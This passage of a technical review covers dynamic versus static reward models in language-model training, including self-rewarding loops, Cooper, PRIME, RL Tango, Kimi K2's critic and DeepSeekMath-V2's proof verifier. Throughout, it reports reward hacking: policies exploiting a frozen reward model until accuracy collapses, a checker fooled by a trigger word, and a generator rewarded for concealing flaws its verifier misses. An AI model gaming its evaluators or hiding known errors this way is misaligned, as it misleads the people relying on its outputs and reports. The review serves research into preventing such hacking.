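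Both safeguards depend on the reward model being revised. If it scores apologies too highly, the policy learns to apologise, the checkpoint that apologises most wins the comparison, and its answers pass the filter. The reward model then trains on pairs in which the answer with the apology is always labelled better. In iterated RLHF, a human labeller could have preferred the other answer.

This did not visibly happen in the experiments. Over two policy rounds with one reward model update between them, Mutual-Taught raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 23.1% to 38.4% and then 54.1%. Three rounds of iterative DPO, which doesn't update its reward model, reached 47.2%. The updated reward model also matched GPT-4o on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, so it had not simply drifted towards the policy's tendencies. However, Mutual-Taught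 already led iterative DPO by 38.4% to 33.6% after the first round, before the reward model had changed. Much of the final 6.9-point lead may therefore come from other differences between the two procedures, such as the choice of checkpoints.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, let the reward model label its own training data. They train it on 15% of a set of human comparisons, hide the remaining labels, and have it estimate the probability that each remaining answer is good. They add a pair to the training data if one answer is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs qualify, they instead select pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, which can pick out the better of two good answers. They then retrain the reward model on the selected pairs and those from earlier rounds, and stop when neither filter yields enough pairs.

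These reward models improved on the 15% version by 7.88% on average, and came close to or sometimes beat models trained on all the human labels. The first filter is meant to select confident judgments, but it is lenient enough to pass a pair at 0.56 and 0.44. More importantly, no filter of this kind can remove mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence.

The finished reward model is static by the definition used here, because it revises itself on answers already in the dataset and then stays frozen while PPO trains the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore address the cost of human labels, but not the problem of a reward model becoming less accurate as the policy changes.

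### When judge and policy share their mistakes

A model that wrongly treats a medicine as safe during pregnancy may recommend it and then give the recommendation the top score for accuracy. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers contain a factual error. If a judge misses 20% of these faulty answers, independently of the policy, then 4% of all answers are faulty but accepted. A judge that shares the policy's factual errors might miss 80% of the faulty answers, which raises the figure to 16%. This second judge could still score well on a test set of answers from other sources, because those contain different mistakes.

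The weakness of self-rewarding methods has been clearest in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing methods do poorly there, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, take a different approach and update its judge using tasks with checkable answers.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran a plain self-rewarding loop long enough that it failed. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and ranked answers by implicit reward, measured against the starting model. They tested the models on five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, social situations and school mathematics. The table also shows their own method, CREAM.

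| Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, average | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| Plain loop, GSM8K only | 78.4% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 75.8% | 64.2% | 59.3% |
| CREAM, average | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

A study that stopped after one round would have reported a small improvement. Yuan's experiment ran two rounds of self-rewarding and the meta-rewarding experiment ran four, so neither rules out a later collapse. Weaker models failed sooner. The average score for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then to 40.1%.

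CREAM is short for consistency-regularised self-rewarding. It trains the model less confidently when its ranking of the answers is unstable from one round to the next. The current model and the previous one each rank the same five answers, which make ten pairs. If the two models agree on seven of the ten, the consistency C for that prompt is 0.7. The method averages C over all prompts and applies it to the best and worst answers:

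loss = C · (DPO loss for the pair) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss for the pair with its labels swapped)

Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap in implicit reward between the two answers. CREAM's loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals C, so with C at 0.7 the gap settles at 0.85. Wang, He and colleagues also tried plain self-rewarding with the DPO loss multiplied by 0.25, which is closer to training more slowly. It reached 81.3% after two rounds, compared with CREAM's 83.4%, so slower training alone does not explain the benefit.

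It is hard to credit the first round's 1.5-point gain in average accuracy to learning from reliable rankings. The researchers report an initial consistency of 0.39 and call it acceptable, but by their formula, any value below 0.5 trains the model slightly towards the reverse of its own ranking.

Successive versions of a model can also share a mistake, in which case they agree and CREAM treats the pair as reliable. After the next round, successive versions agreed on 92% of pairs, but the model still ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly. Wang, He and colleagues ran the same loop with a frozen external reward model, helped by the correct answers to the training questions. The value of this external reward depended on the model being trained. After two rounds, Llama 2 reached 59.4% with the external reward model and 50.5% with CREAM, whereas Llama 3 reached 82.1% with the external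 reward model and 83.4% with CREAM.

### When the two answers become alike

A self-rewarding loop can also lose the difference in quality between its preferred and rejected answers. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Yuan's method for four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. As the policy improved, its worst answers improved too, and the gap between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size.

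Besides the weight that DPO gives each pair, the size of its update depends on the difference between two directions in parameter space:

(direction that makes the preferred answer more likely) − (direction that makes the rejected answer more likely)

If the answers are near-paraphrases, the two directions almost cancel. The paper proves that the size of the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the difference goes to zero as the representations converge.

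They describe this as a collapse of training, but their baseline kept improving, though more slowly. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and then 19.9%. A smaller gradient need not stop training, because common optimisers such as AdamW rescale it. Similar answers are also harder to rank correctly, so the labels may become less reliable as the gradient shrinks, which rescaling does not fix.

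The remedy takes the two answers from different versions of the model. Each round has two phases:

- **Rejected answers from the past.** The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all 14. The lowest-scoring of them becomes the rejected answer, and the current model's best becomes the preferred one.
- **Preferred answers from the future.** DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, one step ahead of the current one. It writes seven more answers, and its best replaces the preferred answer if the current model scores it higher. The current model then trains on the final pairs.

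Each round of this method needs two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds with four ordinary ones. The method reached a win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for the four ordinary rounds. Most of the improvement came from using the old rejected answers, since four rounds with that change alone reached 25.7%. The gains ranged from 12.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to almost nothing for a 3-billion-parameter model, with 3.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

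Anchoring the rejected answers restores the strength of the signal, but the current model's scores still determine which answers count as good. The preference for newer answers that it teaches may also partly be a preference for longer ones, since the initial model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,324 characters and the final model's averaged 2,063. Length-corrected win rates also improved, which suggests that length does not explain the whole effect.

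Wang, Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judge that stayed frozen. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, both in ordinary self-rewarding and in the temporal method. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing a changing judge with a fixed one. The result favours the fixed judge if it is good enough, but the two judges also differ in training and size.

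### What the self-rewarding theorem guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such loops improve rather than degenerate. In this analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, so answers the model is already likely to produce get higher rewards. Each round uses the latest policy as the reference.

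By the formula for the optimal policy, one round with a reward of log π that reaches its optimum raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. When β = 1, this means squaring the probabilities, so four answers that start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% move to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% after one round. The leading answer rises to 72% after two rounds and 91% after three. The order never changes, so the policy gives the answer it initially favored more and more consistently, whether or not that answer is correct.

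The theorem concerns how often the final policy lacks confidence in its own favourite answer. After T rounds with n pairs each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting policy's probability for its most likely answer, so it equals 100 if that probability is always 1%. The constant c is the lowest probability that the most likely answer has for any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely answers. The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero and that the model class contains the optimal policy.

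Fu and colleagues attribute the success of self-rewarding to the second term in the brackets, in which the influence of a poor starting policy shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. By contrast, they prove that a single round must fail often in some cases if the starting policy spreads its probability too thinly. But under their definitions, any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound. Since c is the lowest probability in any round, including the start, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first, even when T is 1.

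The larger limitation is that the bound guarantees only confidence, not that answers are correct or that readers prefer them. Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but a model that concentrates on an answer it favours because of bias satisfies the bound perfectly. A training loop could meet the guarantee while its accuracy fell, as accuracy did in the CREAM experiments.

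The assumption about the reward matches some current practice. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) reviews several methods that train a model on reasoning tasks by rewarding its confidence in its own answers, without labels or an external reward model. These methods can work where the model's most common answer is usually right.

A prompted judge like the one Yuan used is a different function. It scores a finished answer under new instructions, and that score need not rise with the answer's probability. It can score the policy's most likely answer below one the policy rarely produces, so it can correct an error that log-probability would reinforce. It can also change its ranking from one round to the next, or give every answer the same score, such as 4.7 out of 5. The theorem does not cover this kind of judge, and the improvements that Yuan's team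 measured do not test the theorem, although Fu and colleagues cite them in support.

A guarantee for a prompted judge would need an assumption about how often its scores are right, and that varies. In the CREAM experiments, replacing the implicit reward with a prompted judge lowered average accuracy from 80.2% to 77.6% in the first round. The meta-rewarding experiments also used a prompted judge, with a similar Llama 3 model, and the policy improved in every round. But that judge had been trained on graded examples, and its score for each answer was an average of 11 attempts. The meta-rewarding experiments also used GPT-4's preferences to measure improvement, while CREAM's tests counted correct answers.

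## Cooper: a reward model updated at every training step

When a model grades its own answers, training may not correct a mistake that the judge and the policy share. Such mistakes are easier to correct on mathematics problems with known answers, because a program can compare the policy's final answer with the right one. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used such a program to retrain a reward model at every step of policy training. They also trained the same policies with the same reward model frozen, and with the program alone, which allows an unusually direct comparison of static and dynamic rewards.

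### What an answer checker gets right

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a solution, standardizes its format and tests whether it matches a reference answer. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. The reward is static because neither the rule nor the reference answers change during training.

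Such a checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Its precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. Hong and colleagues tested a widely used checker, Math-Verify, on the mathematics part of VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checkers. They compared Math-Verify with Qwen3-4B, a language model prompted to judge whether each answer matched the reference.

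| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 345 | 204 | 15 | 534 | 96% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 543 | 6 | 58 | 491 | 90% | 99% |

Math-Verify's acceptance is strong evidence that an answer is right, since 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were. But it rejected 204 of the 549 right answers, because it needs a clearly marked answer in a format it expects. These made up 28% of its rejections, so a rejection is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

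Precision also depends on how often the policy is right. Half of the VerifyBench answers are correct, but if a policy solved only 20% of its problems and Math-Verify made errors at the same rates, precision would drop to 85%.

Other tests put recall higher. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that three popular checkers had a precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%, which fell to 78% on a harder dataset. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, so a fixed rule can also become outdated by rejecting more correct answers. Recall also depends on a checker's settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a configuration that accepted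 answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

A checker with poor recall can still train a policy well. Suppose its errors are random. A right answer then earns, on average, more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

For Math-Verify on VerifyBench, J is 1 − 0.03 − 0.37, or 0.60. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the policy learns from the gap that J measures, and a smaller gap mostly slows learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

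False positives do far more damage when the policy can trigger them at will. In another experiment in the review, researchers made a checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

### The two stages of a step

Cooper's reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. To train it, Hong and colleagues collected 65,087 solutions to 5,917 problems from 11 language models and kept the 58,738 on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B agreed. VerifyRM was right 89.4% of the time on VerifyBench, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify and 84.2% for a 9-billion-parameter verifier. Ordinary reward models, which aren't given the reference answer, scored between 47% and 53%, about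 the same as guessing.

Each training step then has two stages:

1. **Update the policy.** The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO trains the policy on the scores.
2. **Update the reward model.** For each problem, Cooper picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepted. A helper language model rewrites it into a plausible solution of similar length with a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewrite, the helper tries again. VerifyRM trains on the pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

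Suppose the reference answer is 24 and the policy correctly multiplies 6 by 4. The helper might write nearly the same solution but get 28. VerifyRM then learns to score the correct solution higher.

This arrangement uses the rule only where it is reliable. If the policy writes a correct answer in an unusual format, Math-Verify may reject it, but VerifyRM can still reward it. The reward model loses one possible training example, but Cooper needs only one accepted solution out of 16 to make a pair. If each solution had a 5% chance of acceptance, about 56% of problems would have at least one accepted solution. Cooper skips the reward model's update on problems that have none, so VerifyRM doesn't learn from the hardest problems.

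Many of the policy's rejected solutions may be right, so they would be poor examples of wrong answers. The helper avoids most of this problem by making a mistake on purpose, although the check on its rewrite relies on the rule's less reliable verdict.

### Results on two small models

Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for ten passes through 10,000 mathematics problems. They used each policy's starting model as the helper so that the helper would not bring in outside knowledge. The table shows the average accuracy they report over five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem.

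| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Fixed rule (Math-Verify) | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Training against the frozen reward model left both policies worse than before. The Qwen model's average accuracy fell 16 percentage points to 38.9%, a relative decrease of 29%, though Hong and colleagues give it as 16%. The real loss may be larger, because the model's five benchmark scores after training average 29.2%, not the reported 38.9%. Its scores before training average 54.6%, so the fall would be 25 points, or 47%. The other averages in the table match their benchmark scores.

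On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the Qwen policy's accuracy under the frozen reward model fell suddenly from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. This is overoptimisation, but more abrupt than in the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. The policy's reported MATH500 score is 29.7%, so accuracy presumably kept falling after step 120. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%.

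VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout training, varying by less than half a point, so the frequent updates did not make it worse on that test. This accuracy doesn't explain why updating prevented the policy from collapsing, because the frozen version scored 89.4% and the policy trained with it collapsed. Hong and colleagues did not report VerifyRM's accuracy on the policy's own answers, where the weakness would have shown.

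### How much of this is due to updating

The frozen and updated runs started from the same policy and reward model and used the same problems, so the updates clearly made the difference. It is less clear which feature of the updates was responsible. Over ten passes, Cooper's reward model trained on up to ten new pairs per problem, which the frozen model was not trained on. A useful control would have trained VerifyRM on just as many pairs made from the starting policy's solutions, then frozen it. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the difference came from fresh answers and how much from more training.

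It is also odd that the method works so well. The helper makes wrong answers by altering right ones, so they may never include the kinds of answers the policy uses to exploit the reward model. The method may work because the two solutions in a pair share their length and style, so VerifyRM can only tell them apart by checking the mathematics and learns to rely less on everything else. This is a guess, because the paper does not describe how the policy exploited the frozen model.

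*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a more direct method, APO, which trains the reward model and the policy as opponents, with the reward model adapting to the answers the policy is currently exploiting. According to the survey, updating an evaluator is not enough if the evaluator and the policy converge on a form of hacking that is harder to detect. Cooper has some protection against this because neither model can alter Math-Verify or the reference answers.

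The policy trained with the frozen reward model reached about 58% on MATH500 before it collapsed, roughly where Cooper finished. A developer who tracked test accuracy and stopped training in time might therefore have lost little on that benchmark. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and Hong and colleagues report no run that combines the frozen reward model with a stronger penalty.

Not every frozen verifier collapses. Huang and colleagues applied a rule first and used a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck only the answers that the rule rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rule alone, with no sign of hacking. When they fine-tuned the second checker to be more accurate, the policy learned to exploit it, and its best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. A verifier that gave verdicts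 without written reasoning resisted hacking in a further run, but this design does not guarantee protection, since the policy exploited VerifyRM, which also scores answers directly.

Cooper beat the fixed rule, the harder baseline, by only 0.54 points on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama. It was ahead on four of the five benchmarks for each model, but Hong and colleagues report no repeat runs, and half a point on MATH500 is two or three problems. When they rounded Cooper's rewards to 0 or 1, the only values the rule gives, the lead on Qwen shrank to 0.38 points. Giving credit for right answers that a rule rejects has raised scores more elsewhere, by 2.3 points in the experiment by Huang and colleagues and by 2.6 in a study that Gupta and Joshi review, though with different models and data. The rule may have done well partly because a policy can learn to write its answers in the format the rule accepts.

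The frozen VerifyRM and the fixed rule are both static, but training with VerifyRM made the policy much worse, while training with the rule improved it almost as much as Cooper did. The outcome depended more on how easily the policy could exploit the reward than on whether the reward changed during training.

Cooper also needs a reference answer for every problem, because VerifyRM takes it as input and Math-Verify checks answers against it. Anyone who can run Cooper can therefore use the fixed rule instead, which needs no reward model, helper or second round of training at each step. Hong and colleagues list the need for a checking tool, the extra computation and the reliance on a helper as limitations. Doing without reference answers is difficult. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without them and caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

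A reward model trained alongside one policy may not work well for another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses earlier evidence that rewards learned this way can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's own repaired rewards generally worked on new policies, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Hong and colleagues did not try the final VerifyRM on a new policy, so its usefulness outside the run that produced it is unknown.

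### PRIME and RL Tango: updated evaluators that keep the rule

Unlike Cooper, two other methods reward the policy with the rule's result. They also add an evaluator, updated during training, that scores the intermediate steps. A rule that checks only the final answer gives every token in a solution the same credit, including those in wrong steps, and finer scores might help the policy learn faster.

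*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called PRIME. It uses DPO's implicit reward for each token, but computes it with a separate language model, the evaluator, instead of the policy. With β at 0.05, a token gets a reward of 0.035 if the evaluator assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. At each training step, the policy writes four answers to each prompt and the rule marks them right or wrong. PRIME trains the evaluator on these marks so that the token rewards add up to a high total for right answers and a low total for wrong ones. This doesn't require labels for the individual steps of an answer. PRIME computes the policy's advantage by adding the token rewards to the reward from the rule.

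After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the rule alone. The gain depended on the training algorithm and was only 1.7 points with GRPO. These comparisons test the value of adding an evaluator. To test the value of updating it, Cui and colleagues took an evaluator pretrained on 500,000 extra answers and ran it both frozen and updated. They measured how accurately each version classified the policy's own answers as right or wrong, a measurement missing from Cooper. The frozen evaluator started out accurate but gradually got worse, while the updated one improved and trained a better policy.

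The frozen evaluator declined gradually, with no reported collapse like the one in Cooper, perhaps because the rule's result still counted towards the reward. Starting the evaluator as a copy of the initial policy, with no pretraining as a reward model, worked better than either version. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cautions that implicit rewards may generalise poorly when the answers change. This agrees with the tests by Razin and colleagues and is a reason to keep updating implicit rewards.

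*RL Tango* (2025) uses a verifier that reasons in words and marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. In a solution with K steps, each mark is worth 1/K or −1/K. The policy's advantage combines two parts:

advantage = (1 − α) · (advantage from the final answer) + α · (advantage from the step marks)

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early in training and little chance of misleading the policy later. The verifier is trained with reinforcement learning and is updated once for every three policy updates. It receives a reward when its overall verdict on a solution matches the rule's, plus a smaller one for following the required format. Most solutions were wrong early in training, so the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct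 or incorrect, was rarer.

On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1% with Tango and 37.0% with GRPO using the rule alone, after the same number of policy updates. Tango used more computation because it also ran and trained a second 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the benchmarks are small, so the rise from 10% to 20% on the 2025 AIME amounts to three more problems out of 30.

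As with PRIME, the main comparison has no frozen evaluator. The researchers included one in a smaller test, in which 1.5-billion-parameter models joined the last letters of a list of words. With the verifier frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 steps, then improved as α shifted weight to the rule, but still finished below plain GRPO. Updating both models gave the best result. But the frozen verifier had been trained only briefly, and its scores were inaccurate from the start. So unlike PRIME's control, which shows a good evaluator becoming outdated during training, this test shows that a poor evaluator holds a policy back.

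## Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2: evaluators that improve with the model

Cooper, PRIME and RL Tango all use known final answers to keep their evaluators accurate, and researchers tested them on fairly small models. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have described updating evaluators for much larger models and for tasks with no answer key. Moonshot's Kimi K2 grades its own essays and conversations, and the company keeps adjusting that grading with tasks a program can check. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 grades mathematical proofs, and later versions of the grader learn from labels earlier versions produced.

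### How Kimi K2 judges its own answers

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on two kinds of task. In mathematics, logic and programming, the reward came mainly from answer keys and test programs. In open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, K2 acted as what the researchers call the "critic" and compared its own answers. Kimi's announcement of the model lists writing a research report as a typical open-ended task.

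Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned K2 on public and in-house preference data to give it some initial skill as a judge. During training, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. Two other rules target reward hacking. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good, since a critic might simply accept the explanation. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

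The researchers don't describe rewriting these rubrics during training. Updating the critic can still change how much some rubrics count, because the critic may weigh any that aren't mandatory against its "internal priors".

The policy update works on the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt. For each answer, it minimises the square of

r − r̄ − τ log(π / π_old)

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward, π_old is the previous policy, which wrote the answers, and τ is a positive constant. The expression is zero when the answer's log-probability has risen by (r − r̄)/τ. With τ at 1, an answer one point above the mean should become 2.7 times as likely. These changes build up from one update to the next, because the method measures them from the previous policy and not from a fixed starting model. An updated critic therefore takes over a policy that its earlier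 versions have already shaped, as in iterated RLHF when each round continues from the last.

### Updating the critic with checkable tasks

Throughout reinforcement learning, Moonshot updates the critic using the current policy's answers to checkable tasks. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem and three match the answer key. Pairing each of those three with each of the other five gives 15 comparisons in which the better solution is known. Moonshot does not specify the critic's training loss, so its procedure may differ, but the updates do give the critic evidence about the policy's current mistakes.

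*Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* describes training the critic on verifiable tasks as transfer learning that grounds its subjective judgments in verifiable data, which should also make it better at judging open-ended tasks. This is most plausible where both kinds of task need the same skill. For example, a critic that has learned to notice an unsupported step in a derivation may also notice an unsupported claim in a research report. There is less reason to expect it to become a better judge of jokes or letters of condolence, because an answer key contains no information about humour or tact.

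A direct test would measure how often the critic agrees with people on open-ended tasks before and after the updates, but the reported results include no such figures. Even a clear improvement in agreement would not guarantee a better policy. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the policy that overoptimised against a trained reasoning judge finished 41 rating points below a policy judged by the same model without that training.

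Some of what Moonshot classes as verifiable still depends on a language model's judgment. Programs test requirements such as length limits, but a language model judges instructions that need more interpretation, and another model looks for factual claims that the source text doesn't support. The researchers also added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

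The Kimi K2 team also acknowledges a bias in its rubrics, which reward direct, decisive answers and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions. Updating the critic is unlikely to remove this bias, because the updates don't change the rubrics it applies. Answer keys also do little to correct it, because a right answer gets the same mark with or without a hedge.

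K2 did well on open-ended tasks. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind votes by users. On Moonshot's own set of Chinese prompts, it beat ChatGPT-4o in 65.4% of comparisons and lost in 17.0%. But the models compared also differ in size, pretraining and data. Because Moonshot reports no run with a frozen critic, the results show that the scheme is workable in a model of this size but don't show whether updating the critic caused any of the gain.

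### Training a model to grade proofs

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it without seeing a reference solution. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it is sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 means it is fundamentally flawed.

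The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had an existing DeepSeek model write and revise candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample. The verifier then trained with GRPO, and its reward for each proof was

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

provided that it followed the required format. A verifier that gave 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 would earn 0.5, and one that gave 1 to a worthless proof would earn nothing.

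This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets full marks even if the faults it lists are imaginary. Shao and colleagues closed it by adding a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. They trained the meta-verifier on a set of the verifier's analyses that experts had graded, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that an accurate score with invented reasons earned little.

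On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality grades and the training reward, so part of the rise could reflect its biases. It also checks only the faults that an analysis reports, and is instructed to accept an analysis that finds none, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It can therefore discourage false alarms, but only the comparison with expert scores penalises the verifier for missing a fault.

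### Rewarding the generator for assessing itself

The proof generator is the policy, and the verifier is its reward model. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (agreement between the two scores) · (quality of the self-analysis)

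Agreement is 1 minus the gap between the score the generator gives its own proof and the score the verifier gives it. The next table shows the reward if the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof failed than for claiming it is correct, but a good proof gets a much higher reward than either, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes. The second row shows a weakness. If the generator finds a fatal flaw that the verifier has missed, it gets 0.76 for reporting the flaw and 1.00 for leaving it out. The reward therefore trains the generator to predict the verifier's judgment, which is the same as honesty only when the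 verifier is right.

### Using extra computation to label harder proofs

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become subtler and the verifier more often misses them. The researchers retrained the verifier in rounds on newly written proofs, which needed new labels. Expert labelling became slower as the problems got harder, so they automated it as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
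2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m separate checks of whether the fault is real, and a majority decides.
3. If at least k of the analyses giving the lowest score pass, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that passes, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

Repeated analysis helps when the verifier notices a fault only some of the time. If it has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault and the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will find it and an 86% chance that at least two will. Combining attempts can therefore produce labels that are better than the model's usual judgments, and the next verifier can learn from these labels to recognise such faults in one attempt.

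Repeated checks can't catch a fault that the verifier never notices. A proof with such a fault gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the same mistake. The risk is greater because a misconception can pass between the generator and the verifier. In every round, the generator starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines the skills of writing and verifying proofs. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, though they give no figures.

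The verifier's parameters change between rounds, but the marking scheme stays the same. Within a round, the researchers finish training the verifier before they train the generator against it, so the reward is static while the generator trains, as in iterated RLHF.

### What the competition results establish

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both are gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

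These grades are strong evidence that the verifier had become useful, because experts outside the training loop confirmed the proofs it had helped select. The model's proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 analyses, and it usually identified the real faults in its other proofs.

Two other tests are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested, but only DeepSeek's model had trained against that verifier or earlier versions of it. In the second test, the generator used its own assessments to revise its proofs of shortlisted Olympiad problems up to seven times, and the verifier gave the revised proofs higher scores. The generator had been rewarded for predicting the verifier's scores, so some improvement on this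 measure is unsurprising.

Shao and colleagues do not report training a generator against the first verifier throughout. Their main ablation, with and without the meta-verifier, measures the quality of the verifier's analyses, not of the resulting proofs. The competition scores therefore show that the cycle can work, but not how much of the success came from updating the verifier rather than from longer training, the self-assessment reward or the search. In a control experiment, a second generator could be trained against the frozen first verifier for the same number of steps, and experts could grade proofs that both generators wrote without a search.

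### What the companies disclosed in 2026

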